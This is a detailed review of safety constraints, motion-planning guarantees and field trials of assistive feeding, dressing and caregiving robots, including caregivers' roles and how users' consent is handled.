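| Feeding someone who is watching television | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Feeding someone in company | 90.0% | 95.2% | 35.8% |
| Cooking near the user | 92.0% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 30.7% |
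| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 33.6% |
| Bathing in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| Combing hair during television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 38.4% |
| Combing hair during conversation | 85.3% | 95.7% | 33.3% |

The constraints clearly help, but the results for bathing are much worse than for the other tasks. The range Wu and colleagues give in their text, 82.8% to 96.1%, leaves out both bathing tasks. Bathing also involves a lot of contact.

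These percentages count hard and soft constraints together, so they don't show how often the robot was dangerous. A robot that briefly blocks the television scores the same as one that comes too close to a face. The rate of tasks completed without a collision is more informative. It was around 95% across these scenarios, but about 87% for the same arm in a separate comparison of robots and about 75% for two arms with more limited movement. The remaining cases include collisions and tasks that the robot failed to finish.

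The tests with real robots were small, with five people aged 20 to 26 in each of two scenarios, eating in company and cooking beside the robot. At the meal, participants rated E2-CARE significantly higher for safety, appropriate behavior and satisfaction than the same robot without the constraints. In the kitchen, the robot turned its knife away when someone approached, and participants rated it as safe. The researchers did not test a robot with a knife and no constraints because it would have been dangerous. Young adults who can move out of the way may judge an approaching arm differently from the people who would depend on the robot.

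### Planning around a person who may move

Keeping a distance is a poor definition of safety for a robot that puts a jacket on someone. If the software treats every place the arm might be as forbidden, the robot may simply freeze. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore count a movement as safe if the robot either avoids a collision or makes only gentle contact. They estimate the severity of a possible impact as

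Ω = (e + 1) |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H),

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the person, m_R and m_H are their masses, and *e* describes how much they bounce apart. The value is small when the robot moves along with the arm at nearly the same velocity. It must stay below a maximum that the designers choose.

The robot first learns from recordings how the person's hand tends to move, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then calculates a region that should contain the hand, and another that should contain its velocity, for several steps ahead. It looks for a path that would be safe for every position and velocity in those regions and that ends with the robot standing still. If it can't find one, the robot continues along the last good path and then stops.

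Li and colleagues prove that the person stays safe for the whole session with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step separately. A robot with an independent 99.9% chance of being safe at each step would have only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an incident.

The proof needs several assumptions:

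- the robot's hand and the person's hand behave like single points with mass
- the person always moves in the same way in the same situation
- the movement is smooth, even if there is a collision
- the person remains safe once the robot has stopped

Some of these assumptions are doubtful for many disabled people. Muscle spasms are neither predictable nor smooth, and stopping the robot does not make someone safe if their arm is twisted in a sleeve. Li defends the smoothness assumption for slow robots that yield to pressure. Li also argues that the method could cover less predictable movement, as long as the robot still has a safe way to stop.

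In a dressing test with one person, the robot had to stay within 8 centimeters of the arm because of the size of the armhole. When contact was allowed, it put a sleeveless jacket on the person in 29 seconds and 11 rounds of planning. A version that had to avoid all contact needed 224 seconds and 49 rounds. With a limit of 9 centimeters, the two were about equally efficient, so the benefit of allowing contact depends on how tight the clothing is. The thesis reports a 78% reduction in task time, but that figure matches the reduction in planning rounds, and the time actually fell by 87%.

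The safety proof did not fully cover the robot in this test, because the researchers used a fixed margin of two standard deviations. The wider margins that the theory requires might have kept the robot from finishing its task. The researchers recorded no unsafe collisions in their simulations, which is encouraging but not proof of safety. They tested only physical safety and planned to study later how safe people feel, according to MIT's *Getting dressed with help from robots*.

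### What "guaranteed" covers

These calculations guarantee that the robot respects its listed limits if its information is correct and some movement satisfies them all.

**Correct information.** If the camera in the example above overestimates the distance to the user by 3 centimeters, the filter will work as designed but let the arm come within 7 centimeters of the user instead of 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even with a sound filter, the safety of the whole system depends on its perception. Clothing and bedding make perception harder. Li developed a method that estimates the region where an elbow lies inside a sleeve, with a proof that the region contains the elbow with high probability. In recordings of people getting dressed, it did so between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on the starting position of the arm. This was better than the rival methods, but a robot that relies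 on it would sometimes be wrong about where the elbow is.

The robot's software must also account for the user's movement. Wu and colleagues' barrier condition includes only the robot's movement. Suppose the user is 0.15 meters away and leans forward at 0.10 meters per second while the arm approaches as fast as the condition allows. After about 0.4 seconds the user is inside the minimum distance, although the arm met the condition at every moment. The arm then backs away, but too slowly, and the gap keeps shrinking until the user stops. Running the filter faster would not solve this. The software would have to subtract the user's speed from the speed it allows the robot, or predict the user's movement as Li and colleagues do.

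**A movement that satisfies every limit.** In Silver and colleagues' experiments, the solver had plenty of time and always found a solution. A robot at a real table may lack the time to find such a movement or the space to make it. All these systems then need a fallback, usually stopping. Stopping works well in the middle of a room but badly when the fork is in someone's mouth. Designers should therefore choose the fallback for each stage of a task, with advice from people who know what the user can do if the robot stops there.

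Silver and colleagues say that safety depends on the constraints that programmers write. In Wu and colleagues' knife example, the hard constraints include the distance from people but not the direction of the blade. If the blade's direction is only a soft constraint, the filter could relax it to satisfy something else. Since the language model missed 5% to 11% of the constraints that people listed, it should not be the only source of any rule that prevents injury.

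E2-CARE's constraints must hold throughout a skill, so they can't cover some dangers. Wu and colleagues leave rules about the order of events to future work. One such rule would be that the robot must not offer another bite until the user has swallowed the last one. For a user who can't always swallow reliably, this rule may matter more than any limit on the arm's speed, because a robot could obey its distance and speed limits and still feed the person too quickly.

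### When the robot has to touch the user

A minimum distance of 0.10 meters would keep food from reaching the user's mouth, so E2-CARE switches to a different controller for the last part of the movement. This controller yields to pressure and makes an emergency stop if the force passes a set threshold. During the closest contact, safety therefore depends on the force threshold rather than the distance rule.

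No single threshold suits everyone. The JACO feeding system's limit of 1 newton near the face may protect someone with fragile skin but could interrupt the meal of someone who bites hard on the fork. The tongue pressure that stops Morgan in the SPARCS study from gagging might make someone else gag. Li's impact formula accounts for a person's mass and velocity but not their skin, their bones or which part of the body the robot touches.

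A manufacturer that wants a faster robot may also be tempted to raise the limit, and the proof would still hold. When Li and colleagues doubled the permitted impact in a simulation, from 0.3 to 0.6, the robot reached its goal in significantly fewer steps.

Low force alone does not make contact acceptable, because a robot can use very little force and still hold someone in a position they dislike. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) describes a study in which a robot dressed people while they moved their arms freely or made everyday movements such as using a phone. The robot's software, which learned to adjust to these movements, got the garment further on than the comparison methods, and participants found it more comfortable. They also rated how much the robot restricted their arms.

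In one reasonable arrangement, the manufacturer would set a maximum force that nobody could raise, using standards as a starting point. The user could then choose a lower limit with a therapist or a caregiver who knows their body. The software would treat this personal limit as a hard constraint, so it could not exceed the limit to move faster during a meal. A caregiver who thought the limit was still too high would have to raise this with the user, because the software would not use a weighting formula to resolve the disagreement.

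## Meal-assistance robots tested outside the laboratory

Real meals test the limits that engineers program into a feeding robot, because people cough, chat and push their plates around. Two university teams have tested feeding robots in offices, a cafeteria and people's homes. Both teams let users change how the robot behaved and published detailed logs of what went wrong.

### Why most commercial feeders disappeared

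Disabled people could buy feeding machines long before either project. The Winsford Feeder, based on a design from the 1970s, had a pedal-controlled spoon that the user filled by pushing food with a rod worn on the head. My Spoon, Bestic and Meal Buddy came later. Of the commercial feeders that Nanavati et al. and Jenamani et al. list, only Obi and Neater Eater remain on sale.

Both teams suspect that fixed movements were to blame. A machine that always scoops in the same spot and stops at the same point will sometimes miss the food, drop it or make the user strain to reach it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Obi and Neater Eater also repeat programmed movements and can't detect food or faces. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed had used two Winsford Feeders over more than 20 years, until the second broke. A simple machine can evidently suit someone for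 decades if it stays in production.

The meal-assistance robots still on sale have some adjustable settings. Pisces Health, which sells the Neater Eater, advertises up to five user profiles for it, covering mouth position, serving speed and spoon sensitivity. eSpecial Needs' *Obi 3 Robotic Feeding Device* lists the newest Obi at $12,950, about a quarter of the price of the University of Washington's research system.

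### The University of Washington's system

Nanavati and colleagues developed their JACO feeding system with two community researchers who both had quadriplegia from spinal cord injuries. One of them, Tyler Schrenk, had long let only his mother feed him, but he was willing to adapt to a robot because "it would be me feeding me". He died in 2023, a few months before the team was due to test the robot in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko continued the work.

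Schrenk and the team listed 15 things that can go wrong at a meal. The user may cough, get drawn into a conversation, take half a bite or press the wrong button. The robot may fail to find the face, stop too far away or hit something. Food may fall off the fork, the network may fail, or the room may be too noisy for voice control. Schrenk pointed out that users could deal with many of these problems themselves if they could retry a movement, steer the arm or adjust the robot to the room.

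A user can pause the robot at any time and choose what it does next, such as continuing or going back. If that doesn't help, the user can drive the arm with buttons on the screen. Users can also change the three positions that the arm passes through in each cycle: above the plate, at rest, and in front of the face. When a user edits the position in front of the face, the page shows whether the camera can find the face from there and lets the user try the movement immediately.

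The menu doesn't give users access to the main safety layers:

- **Force cut-offs.** Besides the 1-newton limit near the face, the arm has a limit of 4 newtons in most other movements. Pushing a fork into food takes more, so the limit there is about 50 newtons.
- **A watchdog program.** It checks the force sensor and the emergency stop 60 times a second, and the arm halts if the all-clear stops coming.
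- **An emergency stop.** The team mounts the button where the user can reach it.
- **Limits on the arm's route.** The planning software keeps the arm about 30 centimeters from the face when it moves between its resting positions. Partway through the trials, the team also made the software reject routes with large rotations, which might frighten people.

*An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier joint demonstration by the Washington team and the Cornell team that later built FEAST. The teams tuned the software to accept false alarms about muscle spasms rather than miss a real one. If a user couldn't move their head to press the emergency stop, an experimenter sat beside them with a switch that cut the power. At home, someone else would have to do this, which would reduce the privacy that some users want from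 a robot.

### Six meals on campus

Ko and five people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice, Ko in a cafeteria and the others in an office or conference room. One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third monitored the software. The team did not offer manual driving or most of the settings, so this study mainly tested the robot's standard behavior.

The robot picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. It handled chicken well but struggled with pasta, which rolled away, and with one participant's very soft strawberries. It delivered food to the mouth 94% of the time for one person and every time for the others. But the median bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Four of the five outside participants ranked speed as the most important thing to improve.

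A faster arm would only partly solve this. The slowest eater controlled his phone by voice, so he had to finish chewing and wait for a pause in the conversation before he could send the arm away.

Apart from missed bites, users resolved 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. The first figure overstates users' self-sufficiency. One man accounted for 22 of the 47, mostly because windows kept opening on his phone. Another participant resolved two problems herself, and researchers intervened ten times during her meal.

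The most serious failure involved the emergency stop. During one man's meal, the arm made an extremely large movement on its way to the plate. A researcher pressed the button, but the press didn't register, and a colleague had to shut down the software controlling the arm. Ko ate next, before the team had replaced the button's worn adapter. The arm made a similar movement, and Ko pressed the button himself, which stopped the arm at once. The watchdog checks that the button is connected, but a connected button can still fail when pressed.

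Two smaller incidents also matter for people who want to eat alone. One participant pressed the emergency stop by accident, and the researchers had to restart the software for her. Another pressed "back" by mistake when the fork was near his mouth. The arm retreated but came straight back, because he had turned on a setting that made it continue automatically once it detected his face. The researchers fixed this fault before the next meal.

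Ko and four of the five outside participants agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe. All six rated their sense of independence with the robot at least as high as with their caregivers. But their scores on a standard usability questionnaire corresponded to grades of A+, A, B+, C, D and F. The F came from a man who could already feed himself with a 3D-printed fork holder. He thought the robot would help people who couldn't use a tool like his.

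### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days, eating two meals a day with it. He could change any setting and drive the robot manually. Some days he ate in his wheelchair and others in bed, and his laptop and mouth-operated joystick left little room for the arm. He began every meal by checking the arm's positions.

Lighting caused some of the worst problems. Reflections on Ko's forehead misled the face detection, so a caregiver once put a cap on him. When adjustments didn't help, Ko refused to let the robot approach by itself because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". He steered the fork to his mouth himself, which at first took many button presses. He then worked out a resting position from which rotating a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one press.

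The researchers hadn't anticipated this trick, and it is a good argument for giving users real control. But it bypassed a protection, because the software no longer located Ko's face before the fork moved. Safety then depended on his judgment of the position and on the force cut-off. That seems a reasonable trade-off for someone who knew the system well and trusted his own judgment more than the face detection. It would be riskier for someone whose head moves involuntarily.

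The robot delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in six of the ten meals and picked up at least 80% by itself in five. Ko did the rest by combining automatic movements with manual control. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stays on standby and helps occasionally.

Ko used the robot to eat alongside a caregiver, while watching television, and while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat with it while working, because the robot took too much of his attention. One caregiver said the robot was too limited for what he likes to eat, and another said they sometimes had no time to set it up. Ko didn't expect to use it for every meal, and liked it best at dinner, when he wasn't in a hurry.

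### Spoken commands for a commercial feeder

Some people would rather tell a robot what they want than look for it in a menu. In *VoicePilot*, Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested spoken control of a research version of Obi. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turned each spoken command into a short program. The program could only combine movements the researchers had defined in advance, and the software kept speed and similar values within conservative ranges. Users could also tell the robot to pause or stop.

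In a study at an independent living facility, eleven older adults without disabilities, aged 72 to 91, tried a meal-assistance robot. They had up to three attempts at each of five tasks. Only six got a quick scoop of food on their first attempt. Five people later asked the robot to mix foods, which it had no instructions for. This worked for two of them, because the model had the robot scoop from one bowl after another. The average usability score was 73 out of 100, with individual scores from 50 to 95.

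In an earlier version, the model could choose any speed within a continuous range, which made its changes unpredictable and the robot harder for people to control. Padmanabha and colleagues replaced the range with a scale from 0 to 5, which made the changes more consistent. However, these participants could feed themselves, so the study is better evidence of how well the robot followed commands than of whether it suits people who depend on it.

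### How FEAST changes its own behavior

FEAST lets users make requests in ordinary language about many more parts of a meal. Jenamani and colleagues began by holding 90-minute video calls with 21 people who need help eating. The participants responded to speculative videos and discussed their needs. Two participants were the community researchers, Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury.

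The team sorted the answers into 46 kinds of request. By the team's own count, FEAST can meet 36 of them and the Washington system 17. Some of the difference comes from tasks that the Washington robot doesn't attempt, such as serving drinks. The scoring is also debatable. The team marked the Washington system as unable to detect when a bite is over, although according to the accompanying explanation all the systems can. Unlike FEAST, the Washington system also lets users edit the arm's fixed positions and choose between saved scenes. The list is better evidence of how much people's wishes vary than of which robot is better.

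Each of FEAST's skills, such as picking up a bite, is a behavior tree, which is a branching plan of steps and conditions with adjustable settings. When a user types or speaks a request, the software handles it in four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the request into specific changes to the trees.
2. Ordinary software checks that the steps and settings in those changes exist. If they don't, the model can try again up to three times.
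3. A safety check applies the limits on values and added steps described earlier. A retreat may start only from positions that the team has tested.
4. A language model writes a short summary of what changed and what failed.

A user can ask for a slower approach or a deeper dip in the ketchup, but can't have the model generate a new path to the mouth.

Users have more freedom when they design their own gestures, because the model writes new code to detect them. The team tested this with eight gestures performed by three people without disabilities, who were strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. Detectors scored 0.90 out of 1 when tuned to the individual and 0.63 when not.

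At home, Howe made two gestures, and the detectors classified about 83% of his examples correctly. That accuracy may be good enough for signaling that he has finished wiping his mouth, but it seems low for a signal that brings a drink to his mouth, even with an emergency stop within reach.

The fork's holder also has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, a protection that users cannot have removed on request. The team assessed the design against ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. The paper is inconsistent about one safety rule. The rule allows only a soft silicone fork for feeding outside the mouth, but Whitneck, who leaned forward to take her food, used a metal fork at every meal. The rule may have been meant for feeding inside the mouth.

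### Six home meals and the requests that went wrong

Two users, Whitneck and Howe, each ate three meals at home with a meal-assistance robot, one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. The robot picked up food successfully 89% of the time on average and delivered it 93% of the time. Researchers intervened 18 times, mostly because web pages stopped responding or the marker the robot used to find the mug was damaged. Both users said the robot gave them more control and independence than their caregivers did.

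These figures leave out a meal that Jenamani and colleagues abandoned after the robot fell, probably because of a drop in voltage. They report that the robot remained safe and that they tested it thoroughly before continuing. The robot also fell during Howe's social meal, after giving him a drink. Checking users' requests could not have prevented either fall, because the likely fault was in the power supply.

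An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST also tested it, using ten situations the therapist had made up. The therapist preferred the personalized robot to the default every time, but this was nearly inevitable because each situation called for a change. A more informative result is that, after reading a manual and having one training meal, the therapist needed only 13 requests, two questions to the robot and two interventions by researchers.

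The logs from the home meals and the therapist's test show how requests could fail:

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitneck | Feed me as fast as possible | Drinks and wiping became faster, but the fork did not |
| Whitneck | Use a button to end a sip | The button also applied to bites and wiping |
| Howe | Stop showing confirmation pages (recorded as "top show") | The software turned confirmation on |
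| Howe | Treat a still head as the signal that wiping is over | The reply said the robot would keep his head still |
| Therapist | Bring the wiper to 3 cm from the face | The software refused, because this was outside the safety limits |
| Therapist | Bring food without waiting for a signal | Two attempts changed the wrong setting, and the third worked |

Only one of these requests ran into a safety limit. Most of the others led to permitted changes that the user hadn't asked for, which a range check can't detect. Whitneck wanted the button because the robot mistook her leaning forward for a nod and took the drink away too soon. She needed five requests and two questions to get the arrangement she wanted.

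The robot's explanations were also sometimes unreliable. It reported success after each of the therapist's first two attempts to remove the signal. It also gave the therapist a minimum wiper distance of 15 centimeters, although it had reported moving Whitneck's wiper to 0.07, apparently 7 centimeters. Either the limit had changed or one of the answers was wrong, and a user could not easily have told which.

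Some settings are safe only in certain combinations. The therapist's last request, for the robot to bring food without a signal, is fairly harmless if the fork stops outside the mouth and the diner leans forward. It could be dangerous if the robot puts food inside the mouth of someone who is still swallowing. Gordon and colleagues describe in-mouth feeding that pauses when the mouth is closed, which would help. But FEAST's published check compares each value with its own range, not with the other settings.

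### Menus or open-ended requests

A menu shows users which settings they can change and what the current ones are. Ko called the Washington menu "the sweet spot" because he didn't want to write code. But a menu offers only the options its designers thought of. Ko wanted the fork to approach from below his eyes, and no combination of settings made it do so.

With open-ended requests, users don't have to search through pages of settings, but they also can't see which requests will work or how to word them. Whitneck could probably have solved her button problem in seconds with a page listing the three tools and the signal that ends each one. She thought making a full set of requests for every new place could be tiring, and suggested describing the surroundings and letting the robot propose settings for her to correct.

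Both systems needed manual control when the automation failed. FEAST's users could choose a movement and point to the food in the camera image. Sometimes the robot failed to deliver a bite and went back for another with the first still on its fork. Users then told it to skewer an empty part of the plate, so that it would keep the food and try to deliver it again.

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so a new system would probably misunderstand fewer requests. It would still need limits on what the model may change and a reliable way to show users what it had changed. The best design would probably combine a language model with an ordinary settings page. Users could ask for a change in their own words and then see it on the page, which would take its values directly from the robot instead of from a model's summary. They could still drive the robot manually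 when neither method solves a problem.

### What trials with one or two co-authors can show

All the home meals in these two projects involved co-authors, Ko in one and Whitneck and Howe in the other. Ko's one-button method is a real discovery even if no one else would use it. But, like the small interview studies, these trials can't show how common a problem is or how easily a newcomer would learn the system.

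In the campus study, Ko's usability score earned the system an A, but two of the five outside participants gave it below-average scores. If the team had tested the robot only with Ko, it might have concluded that the robot was easy to use. Whitneck and Howe had been meeting with the FEAST team since November 2022, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the robot less demanding for them.

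The researchers' presence also affected the results. Ko said that without them he would have left a plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour between tasks, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. So the study itself may partly explain why he didn't eat while working. But a user without experts in the room would have had to deal with frozen web pages and lost connections. Newer work doesn't fill this gap, since the meal test by Wu and colleagues involved only five people, all in their twenties.

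### When personalization and caution pulled apart

In both projects, a safety limit sometimes prevented a user from eating comfortably or at all. Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close to her mouth as possible, but it stopped at the 7-centimeter limit. This was too far for her, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6 centimeters during the meal. The therapist's request for 3 centimeters was not granted. The fork could come closer to Whitneck because someone with access to the software was present and agreed that she needed it.

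The Washington team's limit on large rotations caused a similar problem. During one campus meal, the only route the software could find in time exceeded the limit, so the software rejected it and the arm was stuck. The participant couldn't drive the arm manually in that study, so a researcher had to stop the program, raise the limit and restart it. When the same kind of limit blocked the robot in Ko's home, he drove the arm to a better starting point and let it continue from there, which left the limit unchanged for later movements.

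The arm also stopped three times during the same campus participant's meal because the force sensor lost its wireless connection. He still gave the robot the highest usability score in the study. This suggests that safety stops don't always put users off, though he rated the robot after a single meal with researchers present and might feel differently after a month of such stops.

Some limits may have little to do with safety. At her social meal, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself. She kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and said that next time she would make the wait much longer. But 100 seconds is the longest such wait in the range Jenamani and colleagues give. It's hard to see how a longer wait would endanger her, as long as the arm is away from her face.

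These cases suggest that designers should make some limits easier to change than others. Users could set how long the robot waits. The minimum distance from the mouth depends on how far the user can lean, so a therapist could measure this with them and set the limit before the first meal. The force cut-offs and the emergency stop need stronger protection, because a mistake there could injure someone before they had time to correct it. In these trials, researchers could change a limit within minutes. A robot sold for home use would need clear rules about who may change its limits, and a way for the user to reach that person when a limit stops them from eating.

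## Field studies in which caregivers also direct the robot

In the feeding trials, users and researchers made nearly all the decisions about the robot. In daily life, caregivers also direct the robot by choosing what it says, setting its schedule or taking over the controls. Researchers have tried giving caregivers this role in a hospital, two private homes and several care centers.

### Who chose the robots and set them up

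*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes a trial of the feeding robot Nyam at a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. Nyam is an Obi feeder to which engineers had added a camera, a speaker and a screen with a face. A magnet held the spoon so that it would come off in a collision. Hospital staff helped design the robot and chose the nine patients who used it. The patients were aged 52 to 86, all had severely limited upper-body movement, and each ate a snack with Nyam on five days. The researchers describe the robot as easy for caregivers to adjust, but a roboticist calibrated it at the bedside every day, which took about 20 minutes and occasionally 45.

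Henry Evans, the expert user who had wanted a faster feeding robot, had a stroke at 40. He cannot speak and can move only his head and left thumb. His wife Jane is his main caregiver. *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* (Olatunji, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the three summers in which the couple had a Stretch robot at home. An occupational therapist and an engineer from Hello Robot lived with them for a total of four weeks. *Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders* (Ranganeni, 2024) covers all three summers. This work produced AccessTeleopKit, free software for building a personal screen from which the user controls Stretch with a cursor and clicks.

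*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes how Brenda Marquis, who couldn't find enough home care in New Hampshire, emailed a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs. Marquis uses a motorized wheelchair and looks after her husband Brian, who has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. The couple ended up with a Stretch 4 robot, which they call Robbie, through a pilot project run by the professor's laboratory. Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room to prompt Brian to exercise, eat or drink.

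The fourth robot leads conversations. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested software called Speaking Memories on Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet. The software runs reminiscence exercises, in which people with dementia talk about photographs from their own lives. Eleven people with early-stage dementia had one session each. Care staff referred and screened them, and each participant needed a main caregiver who was willing to join in. This requirement excluded people without such a caregiver, who may have the fewest other chances to talk about their lives.

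| Deployment | Who brought in the robot | Who set it up | Who could direct or stop it during use | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona hospital | Hospital staff and roboticists | A roboticist | Patients started each spoonful and could stop eating; a nursing assistant watched the robot | Patients, in interviews |
| Evans home | Hello Robot and university researchers | The therapist and the engineer | Henry, Jane and the live-in staff | Henry and Jane, separately |
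| Marquis home | Brenda | A university laboratory | Brian could answer yes or no to exercise | Both spouses, to a reporter |
| Speaking Memories | Researchers and care staff | Researchers, with photographs from caregivers or participants | Participants chose the photograph; a researcher and a caregiver could step in | Participants and caregivers, separately |

### Passing on knowledge and setting goals

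Caregivers can give a robot useful information without making decisions for the user. Before a Speaking Memories session, the person with dementia or their caregiver uploads photographs and short notes to a website. The notes cover things like what the person cares about, which activities they find meaningful and how to make personal care comfortable. During the session, the person with dementia picks a photograph on a tablet, presses a button and talks. The language model GPT-4o generates the robot's replies from the notes, the photograph, the person's words and snapshots of their face. The person can switch to another photograph at any time.

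When caregivers upload the material, they decide what the robot can talk about, and the user chooses among those topics. This works well if caregivers include what the user would want included. But a daughter might upload material about her parents' wedding and leave out her father's first marriage, and he may not be able to add it himself. Caregivers also knew things that software could not guess, such as a resident's history of trauma or which relatives' names got the resident talking. A robot needs some of this knowledge to avoid upsetting people, but the user may not want it stored on a website.

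Robbie's prompts are closer to goals. A care protocol on the couple's wall lists exercise instructions, reminders about meals, medicine and the evening routine, and prompts to wash. These goals may well be Brian's own. He told O'Brien that he had realized "I can't remember to wash my face and my armpits", and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Reminding someone to do something they want to do but forget is more like keeping their calendar than giving them orders. It would be clearer which of these the robot is doing if Brian wanted a prompt removed, but O'Brien doesn't report who wrote the protocol or whether Brian can change it.

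The therapist in the Evans home separated Henry's and Jane's goals from the start. She used the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, a standard interview in which people name the daily activities that matter most to them and rate how well they manage each one. Henry's five priorities were feeding himself, staying comfortable, flipping a light switch, helping with meals and playing a group game. Jane's list included exercise, laundry and spending time with Henry.

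Listing the user's and caregiver's goals separately makes it harder to mistake the caregiver's for the user's. Henry's and Jane's goals overlapped because Henry wanted to help Jane, his caregiver. He used the robot to tow a laundry basket and a cart carrying his meal. He also believes that nobody will use a device regularly unless it takes the caregiver no time and makes the caregiver's life much easier. Researchers can't assume that every user wants to help their caregiver.

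One version of Nyam was designed to encourage patients to keep eating. If a patient stopped responding, the robot could say that it was time to continue eating, then repeat the message while moving its arm. Hospital staff have good reasons to want patients to eat, but a patient who has had enough may find the prompts tiresome.

### Changing and stopping the robot

AccessTeleopKit let Henry add, move and delete the camera views and buttons on his screen, and it disabled the robot while he did so. He made different screens for different situations. From his bedroom, he used the robot to hand Jane some jam in the kitchen, and he mostly let it drive itself over the longer distances. When he played with his three-year-old granddaughter at her house, he wanted full control and all three camera views. In Ranganeni's laboratory test, five other people with motor impairments built five different screens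 for the same task, which suggests that no single layout would have suited them all.

Henry also helped design some of the physical safeguards. He sketched a feeding tool that holds soft food on a skewer, with a silicone straw to push the food towards his left molar, where his bite is strongest. The skewer slides backward if anything presses on it, and a guard keeps the point away from him.

The team built a version of the robot's controls for Jane's phone. She wanted to check on Henry when he was home alone and, if he had fallen asleep, lower the head of his electric bed so that his neck wouldn't stay bent. In a test, she sent the robot to the bedroom by tapping on a map, then steered its arm to press the buttons on the bed's remote control. The couple could easily agree on this task in advance, which matters because Henry can't object while he is asleep.

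The toolkit accepts only one operator at a time and rejects anyone else who tries to connect, which prevents two people from steering the robot in different directions. But if Jane's phone version works the same way, Henry could wake up while she is connected, see the robot moving and be unable to take over. An on-screen stop button disables the robot's controls, but only the connected operator can use it, and Henry couldn't reach a button on the robot itself. A stop command that works for both of them at any time would let Henry stop the robot even when Jane is operating it.

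In the deployment that Olatunji and colleagues describe, safety depended partly on the live-in staff. The engineers limited the arm to 0.1 meters per second and the base to 0.2 meters per second so that the researchers would have time to step in. These limits would help less in a household without researchers, unless someone else was watching. The base would also take 15 seconds to cross a three-meter room.

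Caregivers in the dementia study wanted more control over the robot. Some residents needed longer pauses after each question, while others did better with a livelier conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest profiles that let staff adjust the pace, emotional tone and choice of prompts without programming. Staff seem well placed to set the pace, since they can see when someone is struggling to keep up.

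### When people refused or disagreed

Most of the disagreements in Barcelona were about what the robot could do. One patient, whom the researchers call Miguel, asked for custard and got fat-free yogurt. The roboticist promised to come half an hour early next time to try to calibrate the arm for custard. Another patient had tried custard on his first day, and it all ran off the spoon. Later patients could have ordinary yogurt or a chocolate dessert, but always from the same brand. A nursing assistant with a spoon could have served any of these, so the patients gave up some choice to use the robot. Some got the usual hospital snack afterwards.

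An 86-year-old woman told the interviewer that it was better for people to eat on their own if they could and that she didn't like the robot, but then agreed that it was good and said she had liked everything. She was willing to continue, but "with all these people", meaning the staff and researchers who came with the robot. Vallès-Peris and colleagues conclude that the robot improved her well-being by bringing her company. She may also have been polite because she enjoyed the visitors, and nobody offered her their visits without the robot.

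A woman over 85 in the dementia study refused more clearly. She was resistant and agitated before her session began, but it went ahead and ended after five minutes and four exchanges. She had given written consent, but that doesn't show whether someone wants to talk to a robot on a particular day.

The study's automatic measures show how software could miss such a refusal. The software classed nothing she said as related to the photograph, but gave her the highest possible score for attention because she looked at the robot or its tablet throughout. A robot that relied on the attention score would have carried on. Zhao and colleagues propose software that detects a person's willingness and then backs off, tries to re-engage them or calls a caregiver. Backing off seems right for someone who is agitated. Deciding whether to try again is harder, and a caregiver who knows the person would probably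 do it better than the robot.

Robbie at least asks first, saying "Do you want to exercise now?" and waiting for a yes or no. O'Brien describes an occasion when Brian said yes. How much the question matters depends on what Robbie does after a no. It could leave him alone, ask again ten minutes later or tell Brenda.

### Alerts, monitoring and consent

The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes the laboratory's plan for a robot that reminds someone to take their medicine and, after a few failed attempts, alerts a caregiver elsewhere. A smart watch would help gauge the person's activity and health. O'Brien doesn't say whether Robbie alerts caregivers when reminders fail.

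An alert of this kind doesn't show whether the person refused, forgot or didn't hear the prompt. The caregiver needs to know which it was, so they can remind someone who forgot or talk with someone who refused. The robot could ask the user and pass on the answer. Users could also decide ahead of time which missed prompts are worth an alert, since a missed heart pill may justify a phone call but an unwashed face hardly does.

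Even simple prompts require some monitoring. Robbie combines its cameras with sensors around the apartment to determine where it is and who is in the room, and it gives the washing prompts only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. This timing makes the prompts more useful and probably less annoying, but it requires the system to track when he goes to the bathroom. A sensor at the door could do this without a camera inside.

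Speaking Memories collects far more data, including voice recordings and pictures of people's faces. Zhao and colleagues write that raw recordings stay on local machines and never reach outside companies. But they also describe sending facial images to a hosted version of GPT-4o, and list their dependence on a commercial cloud model as a limitation. People with dementia and their caregivers would need to be told plainly how their data is handled before they could agree to it.

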